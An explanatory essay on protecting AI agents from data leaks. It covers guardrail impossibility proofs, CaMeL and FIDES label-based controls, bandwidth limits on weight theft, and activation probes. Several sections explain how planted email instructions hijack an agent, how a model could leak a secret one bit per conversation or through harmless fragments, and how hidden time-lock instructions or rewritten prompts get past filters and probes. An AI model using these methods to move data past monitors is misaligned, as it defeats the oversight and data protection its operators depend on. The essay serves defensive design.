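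Search results also depend on when the software applies the permissions. Suppose an employee may open a fifth of the company's files, spread evenly across subjects. If the database picks the ten closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, about two remain. If it searches only the permitted files, the employee gets ten.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. Vector and embedding weaknesses dropped from eighth to ninth place, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The ranking is a weak guide to how often such leaks happen, because three quarters of it is based on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on recorded incidents. Two security vendors disagree about whether the entry changed. Invicti describes its scope as unchanged, while Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters* reports that OWASP widened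 it to include recovering text from vectors, a risk the 2025 entry already listed. Versa Networks also reports that the new edition counts embeddings among the places where sensitive information can leak.

Access rules don't help once someone has the vectors, so researchers have also tried to make the vectors less revealing, most commonly by adding random noise. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base with texts of up to 32 tokens. At a noise level of 0.01, the average search score fell by 2%, while the similarity between recovered and original wording fell by 87%.

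Search tolerates this noise because the right passage only has to stay closer to the query than the others, whereas exact recovery depends on fine differences. But the range of noise it can tolerate is narrow. GTR-base returns 768 numbers, so if the vector has length 1, a typical number is about 1/√768 = 0.036. Noise of 0.01 is about a quarter of that. Noise of 0.1 is nearly three times that, and in the team's full results it reduced the average search score from 0.30 to less than 0.01.

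The 2% figure is encouraging, but the attack in this test was trained only on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on noisy ones might recover more. They also warn that even a poor reconstruction could expose broader facts, such as a patient's area of treatment.

Another proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes this as having no effect in practice. Multiplication changes a vector's length but not its direction, and an attacker can easily set the length back to 1.

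Encryption is stronger, but it only protects against people who don't hold the key. Ordinary disk encryption protects the data if a disk or backup is stolen, but not from the operator of an outside database, who normally has to decrypt the vectors to compare them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, and Morris and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Kim, Lee and Oh to compare embeddings this way. It can in principle preserve the search results almost exactly, but it usually makes the calculations much slower, which is a serious drawback for a database that has to compare each search phrase with millions of vectors.

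## Can every channel be covered?

A claim that every channel is covered can mean that somebody has listed all the channels, that every transfer must pass a check, or that every check decides correctly. Engineers can force every intended transfer through a check if they build the system around it. Nobody can guarantee that a list of channels is complete, and no check can always apply rules about meaning correctly.

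### Listing every channel

An auditor can look for channels systematically by listing everything two programs share, then marking which program can change each item and which can observe it. Anything that one program can change and the other can observe is a channel. If the system's description contains three shared files and a message queue, the auditor can check all four and prove that the list is complete.

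The proof covers only what the description contains. Formal security models usually start from a finite set of objects, such as files and devices, and software built from a model controls access only to those objects. The set may leave out the processor's speed, which Lampson's covert channels relied on. An auditor who adds the processor then has to consider its memory cache, temperature and power consumption. Each added detail can reveal another channel, and no description of a physical machine contains every detail.

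Lists of software channels have similar gaps. The office agent's nine channels do not include automatic image requests like the one in EchoLeak, or the timing of the reply as it streams to the user. Testing can reveal missing channels, but finding none doesn't prove that the list is complete.

Missing some channels matters less for stopping accidents and ordinary theft than for stopping a determined spy. Desjardins lost data through USB keys and Google through web uploads, and any reasonable list of channels would have included both.

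### Forcing every transfer through a gate

More than fifty years ago, operating system designers worked out how to make a check unavoidable. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a person or program to reach a file, device or other resource. It must be tamper-proof, impossible for any program to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. Weissman, in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, also argued for isolating the security mechanism so that people could examine it for correctness and completeness.

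In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made complete mediation a general design principle, which requires the system to check every access to every object. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, the system should also refuse access unless a rule permits it.

The failures described earlier broke these requirements in different ways. In the Swiss test, malware that controlled a workstation could switch off the DLP products, and product B checked files only for the applications it supported. Equifax's device was on the right route but let through any traffic it couldn't decrypt, the opposite of a fail-safe default. A guard model with 8 billion parameters is too large for anyone to analyse fully.

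A designer can get around the size problem by using a small, separate program to enforce the guard model's verdicts. The program holds each message until the guard model returns a verdict, and blocks the message if none arrives. Engineers can then verify that no message bypasses the program, even though they can't verify the verdicts.

For the office agent, this would mean running it in an isolated environment whose only connection leads to the gate. The gate holds the passwords for the mailbox, the file search and the ticket system, so the agent can use those systems only through the gate. Any program the agent starts has the same restrictions. The engineers have to show that the environment has no other exit, which is a much smaller job than inspecting every tool.

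The difference grows with the number of tools. Suppose developers attach a separate check to each of 40 tools, and each check has a 98% chance of working. The chance that all 40 checks work is 0.98^40, or about 45%. A gate avoids this problem for every tool behind it.

A gate also adds delay, and everything stops if it fails. The place that covers the most routes may receive the least useful information, as with the kernel control in Toyoda and colleagues' comparison. The gate's own code may also have mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that even in systems built for security, "design and implementation flaws provide paths that circumvent the intended access constraints".

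A system can cover all its intended channels, but only if its builders plan for this and their code is correct. Side channels remain because the gate can't stop an outsider from timing the traffic. A gate can decide some cases without interpreting the content, for example by enforcing rules about where labelled data may go, but other cases depend on what a message means.

### Judging what content means

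In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that no check on a model's text can always correctly apply a rule about meaning, such as a ban on explaining how to commit tax fraud.

One of their arguments concerns models that write computer programs. It has three premises:

- The rule depends on what a program does when it runs, whatever its code looks like.
- The rule permits some behaviour and forbids other behaviour.
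- Programs can use unlimited memory and time.

Given these premises, Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no algorithm can classify every program correctly. Suppose a program performs a calculation and then emails out the customer list. If the calculation never ends, the program never sends the email. A perfect checker would therefore have to determine whether any given calculation ends, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. This is a case where the result in *No Perfect Guardrail* applies, since that paper left open which policies no algorithm can decide.

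Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, a checker could follow a program on a real computer through every state it can be in. But even 300 bits of memory have 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also allows a cautious checker that blocks every program able to email the customer list, along with some harmless programs, which may be acceptable.

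Their other argument works for replies of limited length, so it doesn't need unlimited memory. It assumes the following:

- The model can apply any reversible change to its reply that a user describes, such as an encryption.
- If a text is forbidden, a disguised version is forbidden too whenever the recipient can undo the disguise.
- The guard doesn't know which disguises the recipient can undo.

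Suppose the guard permits the reply "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" and forbids a customer's account number. A reversible code can swap the two, so the sentence about the parcel could encode the account number. The guard can't rule this out and has to forbid the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted reply, so the guard must either forbid everything or permit everything.

This follows only if the guard is allowed no mistakes, because the argument treats a merely possible disguise as if it were certain. Anyone who wrote that particular code would already know the account number, so they would learn nothing from the reply. To extract an unknown number, a user needs a method that works for any number, and simple methods of this kind tend to produce strange-looking text that a guard can notice. Glukhov and colleagues concede that an attacker would normally need a general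 method like this.

The strict all-or-nothing result doesn't apply to guards that judge the prompt and reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The argument also leaves out guards that read a model's internal state.

### Harmless pieces that combine

A guard can classify every message correctly and still let a secret out in parts. An agent might reveal a customer's birth date in one conversation, the postcode in another and the employer in a third. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they may identify the customer. Glukhov and colleagues call requests split up this way mosaic prompts. Their main example is malicious software, whose functions can each have an innocent use.

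The argument holds only if the forbidden result can be divided into permitted parts, the user can ask for them in separate conversations, and the guard evaluates each conversation separately. The user must also know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, which greatly limits the danger. For example, a model that is allowed to write every letter of the alphabet can supply the parts of any written secret, but the letters are useless to someone who doesn't know their order.

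In the extreme case, the user needs no such knowledge. If the guard permits at least two different replies, the model can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and reveal one bit of the secret per conversation. The model must be able to convert text into bits and follow conditional instructions, and the input guard must let the instructions through. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues thought GPT-4 would struggle with the conversion. It should now be much easier for agents that can run code.

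One remedy is to have the guard store earlier conversations, but the computation needed to check combinations of replies grows quickly. A thousand replies to one user form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The guard also can't detect what the user has learned elsewhere or through a second account. This approach is more likely to work for known items, such as the fields of one customer's record, because the guard can keep a running count of how many have gone to the same person.

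Agents make the problem worse in one way, because a tool may combine the fragments. If an agent writes three individually harmless fragments to a file and emails it, the recipient gets them already assembled. But all three fragments pass through the company's own systems, where a gate could check the finished file before it leaves.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) examined what a filter can detect if it has less computing power than the model it protects. Their main result uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

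Solving the best-known puzzle, from 1996, means squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. The creator made n by multiplying two secret primes, and knowing the primes allows a shortcut. If n has 2,048 bits and the puzzle takes a billion squarings, the creator needs only about 3,000 multiplications, while everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to do all the squarings one after another.

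The proof hides such a puzzle in an ordinary prompt. An innocent request can be worded in many ways, and the choice of wording can encode hidden bits. Here those bits contain the puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted with its solution. Because the bits look random, the prompt looks like any other innocent request. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and read the instruction, but a much faster filter doesn't. The filter must either let the prompt through or block innocent requests as well.

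Related theorems cover stronger filters but require stronger assumptions about the model or about harm. In the table, "any practical filter" means any filter that runs in polynomial time, that is, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

| What the filter can do | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Check prompts, but much faster than the model runs | Time-lock puzzles exist |
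| Check prompts, any practical filter | One-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist, and the attacker and model share a secret key |
| Check prompts, any practical filter | Public-key encryption exists, and the model holds the secret half of a key pair |
| Check prompts and replies, even with more computation than the model uses | Time-lock puzzles exist, and neither the filter nor the model can directly evaluate harm |
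| Rewrite prompts before the model reads them | A hidden watermark in text can survive the rewriting |

The proofs about prompts also assume a large variety of innocent prompts and a filter that can't inspect the model's internals while in use. Their biggest limitation is that they construct a model designed to find and obey the hidden instruction. They show that no such filter is safe for every possible model, but not that commercial models can be attacked this way.

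Ball and colleagues admit that their model may be contrived, but they point out that flaws which looked artificial have caused real losses before. Their example is a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum that took over $60 million. That is a good reason to take their result seriously, but their theorems don't fully support their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. Such filters may still stop most attacks on a real model, though they can't guarantee safety for an arbitrary one.

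A company could avoid the speed gap by using a filter as powerful as the model. This would be expensive, and someone would have to verify that the filter itself was trustworthy. The proof also doesn't cover a probe on the model's internal numbers, which is cheaper, but the probe might still miss the hidden instruction.

### Whether the discoveries of 2026 affect the proofs

A faster algorithm can't undermine Rice's theorem or the argument about disguised replies, but it could undermine Ball and colleagues' theorems, which depend on certain problems being slow to solve. AI systems made several discoveries in this area in 2026.

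In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, explains that the new algorithm doesn't carry over to all problems whose solutions are easy to check, and gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. The theorems about filters don't assume the hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect them.

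A proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, would do more damage, because it would rule out one-way functions and public-key encryption, and two rows of the table would lose their main assumption. The question was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Even if P = NP, an attacker who shared a long random key with the model could use it to hide one message, because encryption with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once relies on no unproven assumption.

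The effect on time-lock puzzles is less clear. A large quantum computer would break the 1996 puzzle, so researchers have built others on a version of learning with errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves very large cases of some structured versions of this problem much faster than earlier methods. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest current standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. It also describes the evidence for unstructured lattices as stronger than before. Aaronson (2026) agrees in *Now It Can Be Told* that the unstructured problem apparently remains unbroken. The algorithm therefore threatens only puzzles that rely on structured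 lattices, and for now only in theory.

A new encryption weakness that governments have not explained could matter more. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the weakness affects algorithms "currently in use" but declined to name them. If it affects the RSA encryption system, the 1996 puzzle, which uses RSA numbers, might fail even without a quantum computer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American guidance issued that week still suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which is weak evidence against a complete break.

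None of this gives a company more reason to trust its filters, because an advance that disproved all the cryptographic assumptions would also break most of the encryption protecting its data.

### How much the proofs matter in practice

Proofs about the worst case don't determine how often a guardrail makes mistakes on ordinary traffic. For example, programs routinely solve large 3-SAT problems, although nobody knows a method that is fast on every one. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm, despite its better worst-case guarantee, will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use. Similarly, the last Anthropic system described earlier refused very few real requests, and testers rarely got past it.

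But a low average error rate is poor evidence that a filter will stop deliberate leaks. Attackers who can study a defence and adapt to it often defeat filters that did well against a fixed set of known attacks.

A guardrail can also block whatever it can't read, which stops many encrypted or encoded replies. This doesn't stop Ball and colleagues' hidden instruction, because that prompt is readable, or harmless pieces that combine into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues describe a much stricter version that allows only approved inputs and replies. A bank could reasonably use this for an assistant that answers 50 standard questions. It could check all 50 replies, but there are 50^5, or about 312 million, possible sequences of five replies to check. The office agent could hardly work this way, because each customer's complaint is different.

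The best argument for imperfect checks is that they make misuse harder. Glukhov and colleagues accept that better detectors make a defence harder to bypass, and recommend combining them with access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic's tests support this argument, since some disguises that got past its guards also made the model much worse at difficult questions.

Monitoring can be useful even when it misses most individual conversations. Suppose an attacker extracts a 128-bit key at one bit per conversation, and the company has an independent 2% chance of noticing each conversation. The attacker finishes unnoticed with probability 0.98^128, or about 8%. But a six-digit passcode takes only 20 conversations, so the attacker finishes unnoticed about two times in three.

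## What protects an AI system when inspection cannot?

An agent that can't connect to an outside server can't send it a secret in any encoding. Removing a channel doesn't require judging content, but the agent also loses whatever it used the channel for. Other defences keep the channel and rely on information other than the text, such as where the data came from or how much of it is leaving.

### Removing channels

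Administrators can block all network access except to a short list of destinations. For the office agent, the list might contain only the mail server, the file search and the ticket system. A new tool that needs another site fails until somebody adds that site. The failure is annoying, but people notice it, whereas nobody notices a tool that works without a check.

A permitted destination can still leak data. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that if an agent may send email, a planted instruction can make it put secrets in a plausible message. The mail server is on the allowlist, but it delivers to any address. A cloud storage service has the same problem if outsiders can open accounts there. The allowlist therefore has to restrict recipients and accounts as well as servers.

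The developer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. The office agent does all three. A company could split the job so that one agent reads customers' emails and another searches the company's files. But if the agents can exchange free text, an instruction planted in an email can still reach the agent that searches the files.

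OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Instructions planted in an uploaded file or a cached web page can still reach the model and distort its answer.

### Links that an agent opens

Opening a web page also sends data, because the site receives the full address the agent requested and usually records it. A planted instruction could make the agent put private data in that address, as in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, much as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people may learn to click through them.

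OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records public addresses the way a search engine does. The agent can automatically load any address in that record, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's data. Otherwise, the software prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

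The site's owner can still see which public page the agent opened, and when. The choice of page can reveal some information, but far less than an address the agent can fill with text. Private links to shared documents probably trigger warnings, because a public crawler would not have seen them. OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on how many leaks the rule stops or how often it interrupts harmless work. The rule also doesn't make the page's contents trustworthy.

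OpenAI uses the same mechanism for searches and page visits in its Atlas browser and Deep Research feature. When information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, the software either shows it to the user for confirmation or blocks it.

### How labels stop a forwarded file

Information-flow control leaves the outbound channel open but restricts which data can pass through it. Suppose the worker asks the office agent to summarise a customer's email in a ticket. The email contains a complaint and a planted instruction to forward the company's refund file to an outside address.

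In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system called CaMeL that handles such cases with two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes its design. Applied to this email, it would work as follows:

1. A "privileged" model receives the worker's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets a summary and puts the summary in the ticket.
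2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the summary. It has no tools, so it can't forward anything even if it believes the planted line.
3. The software that runs the program records that the summary came from the email. Before each tool runs, it checks whether the rules allow data from that source.

The refund file stays where it is because the program has no step for sending it, and the email arrived too late to add one.

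A harder case is a request to send the customer "the document they asked for", because the email legitimately determines which document to send and perhaps the address. Willison's 2023 two-model design did not track where data came from, and a planted line in the email could have made the quarantined model return an attacker's address. CaMeL records that the address came from the email. If the rule for sending requires a trusted recipient, the system needs the worker's approval before sending anything.

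*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model work one step at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data a label for trust and a list of permitted readers. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who could read all the sources may read the result. The labels remain if a model translates, summarises or encodes the data, so the system doesn't have to recognise the data in its new form.

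When a tool returns the email, FIDES stores the untrusted text and gives the planning model only a name for it. The planning model can pass this name to the quarantined model and put the resulting summary in the ticket without reading the email or the summary. To find out whether the customer wants a refund, it can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so the answer cannot carry an instruction. It can also open the full text, but FIDES then treats the rest of the conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as forwarding a file.

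The reader lists can also prevent accidents. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent answers an inbox containing Priya's preview of the quarterly sales and a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. A reply based on both emails has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

### Protection and completed tasks

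Both systems' main test is *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 tasks such as managing email, booking travel and using a bank's website. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, since superseded. After removing misjudged cases, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. A defence that discards unneeded tools before the agent starts work let 20 through. FIDES let none through with its policy checks on. With the checks off, it let 21 through because the planning model could still open untrusted text and act on it.

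The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but they reduced the share of tasks it completed by much more. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

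FIDES failed some tasks by design. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. In other failures, GPT-4o confused the names of stored data. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

The perfect security result depends on how the team labeled data. They marked a type of data as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do this because it doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write.

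*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack part of the benchmark even with its policy checks off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching those checks on halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Most such tests use attacks that try to add a new action, which CaMeL already prevents by separating its two models. The checks matter when an attacker changes the address or amount in an action that the user requested.

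### Reducing the cost

An agent that knows the security rules can take them into account when it plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built on top of FIDES that sees the labels and each tool's policy. Prudentia has to justify opening untrusted text before it opens it. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

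With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals over the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve good actions and reject bad ones, but somebody who vouches for a long email without noticing a planted line would authorise that line too.

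Labels that spread too far cause much of the remaining burden. A model reads its whole context at once, so the safe assumption is that every input affected every output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually mattered and removes the other labels. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels at a miss rate of 3.9%, and a policy using the remaining labels blocked all 34 attack calls. That is a good result, but 34 calls are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 8%. The method also replaces a guarantee with an estimate, and that guarantee is part of the reason for using labels.

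Dividing the work among more agents keeps labels from spreading as far. But *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the number of connections to monitor can then grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents that can all contact one another have 45 connections, and twenty have 190. The paper also finds that no arrangement of agents reliably prevents a drop in completed tasks, so a system needs approved ways to remove a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists such exceptions among the field's open problems, because an agent sometimes has good reason to follow an outside document or release selected private information.

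### What labels leave open

Label-based protection works only if the labels are correct. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets a label therefore gets no protection and no warning. Microsoft asked developers whether to make "untrusted" the default, which seems clearly safer. The experimental version of FIDES for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool doesn't yet cover every tool.

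Even careful labels can be wrong. GitHub's software for connecting agents labels files from private projects as trusted, so a customer's email that an employee pasted into such a project would count as trusted too. CaMeL and FIDES also treat the user, the planning model and the tools themselves as trusted, so they don't protect against instructions planted in a tool's description.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Khodayari et al., 2026) explains that a screenshot mixes trusted and untrusted content, with no separate values to label. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the privileged model write a plan with a branch for each situation it expects. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of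 the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Nobody could add an action to the plan, but false information on the screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch.

False content is also a problem for text. A planted line could make the quarantined model return an empty summary of the complaint. This would not break any data flow rule, but the worker would receive a useless ticket.

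Policies also need people to write and maintain them, and people who have to approve many actions may start approving everything. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. Tallam and Miller suggest asking for confirmation only when untrusted data would change something, and reserving stricter approval for irreversible or external actions. This should reduce confirmation requests, but somebody still has to classify the tools correctly.

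The labels in FIDES track data but not how that data influences an agent's decisions. If an agent opens a public ticket only for customers who owe money, the ticket's existence reveals the debt even if its text doesn't. FIDES's guarantee excludes such leaks, as well as leaks through timing and message size. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because a stronger one would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

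Garby and colleagues found gaps of this kind in CaMeL's tracking and built an agent with a stronger, computer-checked guarantee. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The proof covers how labels spread, but people still have to choose the labels and policies.

### Limiting how much can leave

In May 2025, Anthropic described a defence that relies on the large size of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. The company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Encrypting the weights would hide their contents but not their size.

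If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second, perhaps before anyone investigated. Copying them at 1 megabyte per second would take more than 11 days.

Anthropic called its limits preliminary and didn't publish them in the announcement. It expected to eventually set them low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, so they were evidently not yet that low. In its full report on these protections, Anthropic said it expected its first implementation to be imperfect. The work also required Anthropic to find out what data normally left its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

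A bandwidth limit does little to protect a password, as the capacity arithmetic showed. For customer records, a company can limit records instead of bytes. The office agent seldom needs more than a few customers' records to answer one complaint. A limit of five customers per job would restrict a successful attack to those five, however the agent disguised the data. The company would also need a way to approve the occasional job that needs more, and a daily limit, since an attacker could try again in the next job.

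### Monitoring a model's activations

A model must compute a reply before writing it, so a probe on its activations (the internal numbers from that computation) might detect that the model is handling a password before base64 encoding hides it from a text filter. This is plausible, but the best published results from a developer that uses such probes in a public product are for a different task.

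In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The researchers studied only prompts and left output monitoring to later work.

A simple probe that scores every token and averages the scores missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. If 100 harmful tokens appear among 900,000 harmless ones, they make up about one part in 9,000 of the average. The team's preferred design averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't dilute the signal. The table compares this design with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a separate judge.

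| Test material | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

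The probe's results are impressive given that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judge. But they come from test sets, and error rates on Gemini's live traffic could differ. The team also found that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Even a 0.7% false positive rate produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million short prompts are attacks. The probe would catch about 91 and raise about 7,000 false alarms, or 77 for each attack caught. It therefore works better as a first filter. When the team sent the 8% of prompts that the probe was least sure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the uncertainty in this comparison was large.

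A probe with excellent test scores may still be a poor alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence that a monitor can score 0.998 out of 1 without identifying malicious content, presumably because the harmful and harmless examples also differed in some other way. Another monitor scored 0.94, but intervening in response to its warnings could make agents less successful. Probes can also become unreliable when a developer updates the main model, because the same text may then produce different activations. The developer should therefore retest the probe after every model update.

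### Keeping the checks running

All of these defences can fail silently, as Equifax's inspection device did. One way to detect a failure is to compare the number of tool calls with the number of verdicts the gate recorded. If the software around an agent ran 5,000 tool calls yesterday and the gate recorded 4,200 verdicts, 800 calls went unchecked. A separate system should compare the counts and raise the alarm, because a check that has crashed can't report its own failure.

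The counts can match even if the check approves everything, so the company should also regularly send harmless test data through every channel. For the office agent, the company could invent a customer with a forbidden account number and put that number in a typed request, an email, an attachment, a search phrase, a ticket and every other channel. Attachments need a test for every file format the company uses. To test the labels, staff could email the agent and ask it to forward an invented file to an outside address the company controls. If the file arrives, a label or a policy is wrong.

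Frequent tests limit how long a fault can last. If a check stops working at a random moment, a daily test finds the fault after half a day on average, and a monthly test after about 15 days. Companies should also test after each vendor update, since the fault that exposed confidential emails to Copilot appeared without any change to customers' settings.

The basic test should use an item that a working check always catches. A detector that catches 95% of leaks will miss, on average, one varied example in 20 even when it is working, so a single miss could cause a pointless investigation. Varied examples are still useful for measuring accuracy over time.

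When a check fails, the system should block the action. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI also recommends keeping a record of each decision and what happened afterwards. Blocking interrupts work even when failures are rare. If a check fails to return a result for one call in 1,000 and a job makes 20 calls, about 2% of jobs stop. Retrying each failed call once would reduce this to about one job in 50,000 if the failures were independent, but it wouldn't help during a long outage.

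An operator can limit the disruption by holding only the actions that send data and letting the agent continue to read and draft. Staff also need a way to send urgent replies themselves, or they will be tempted to switch the check off.
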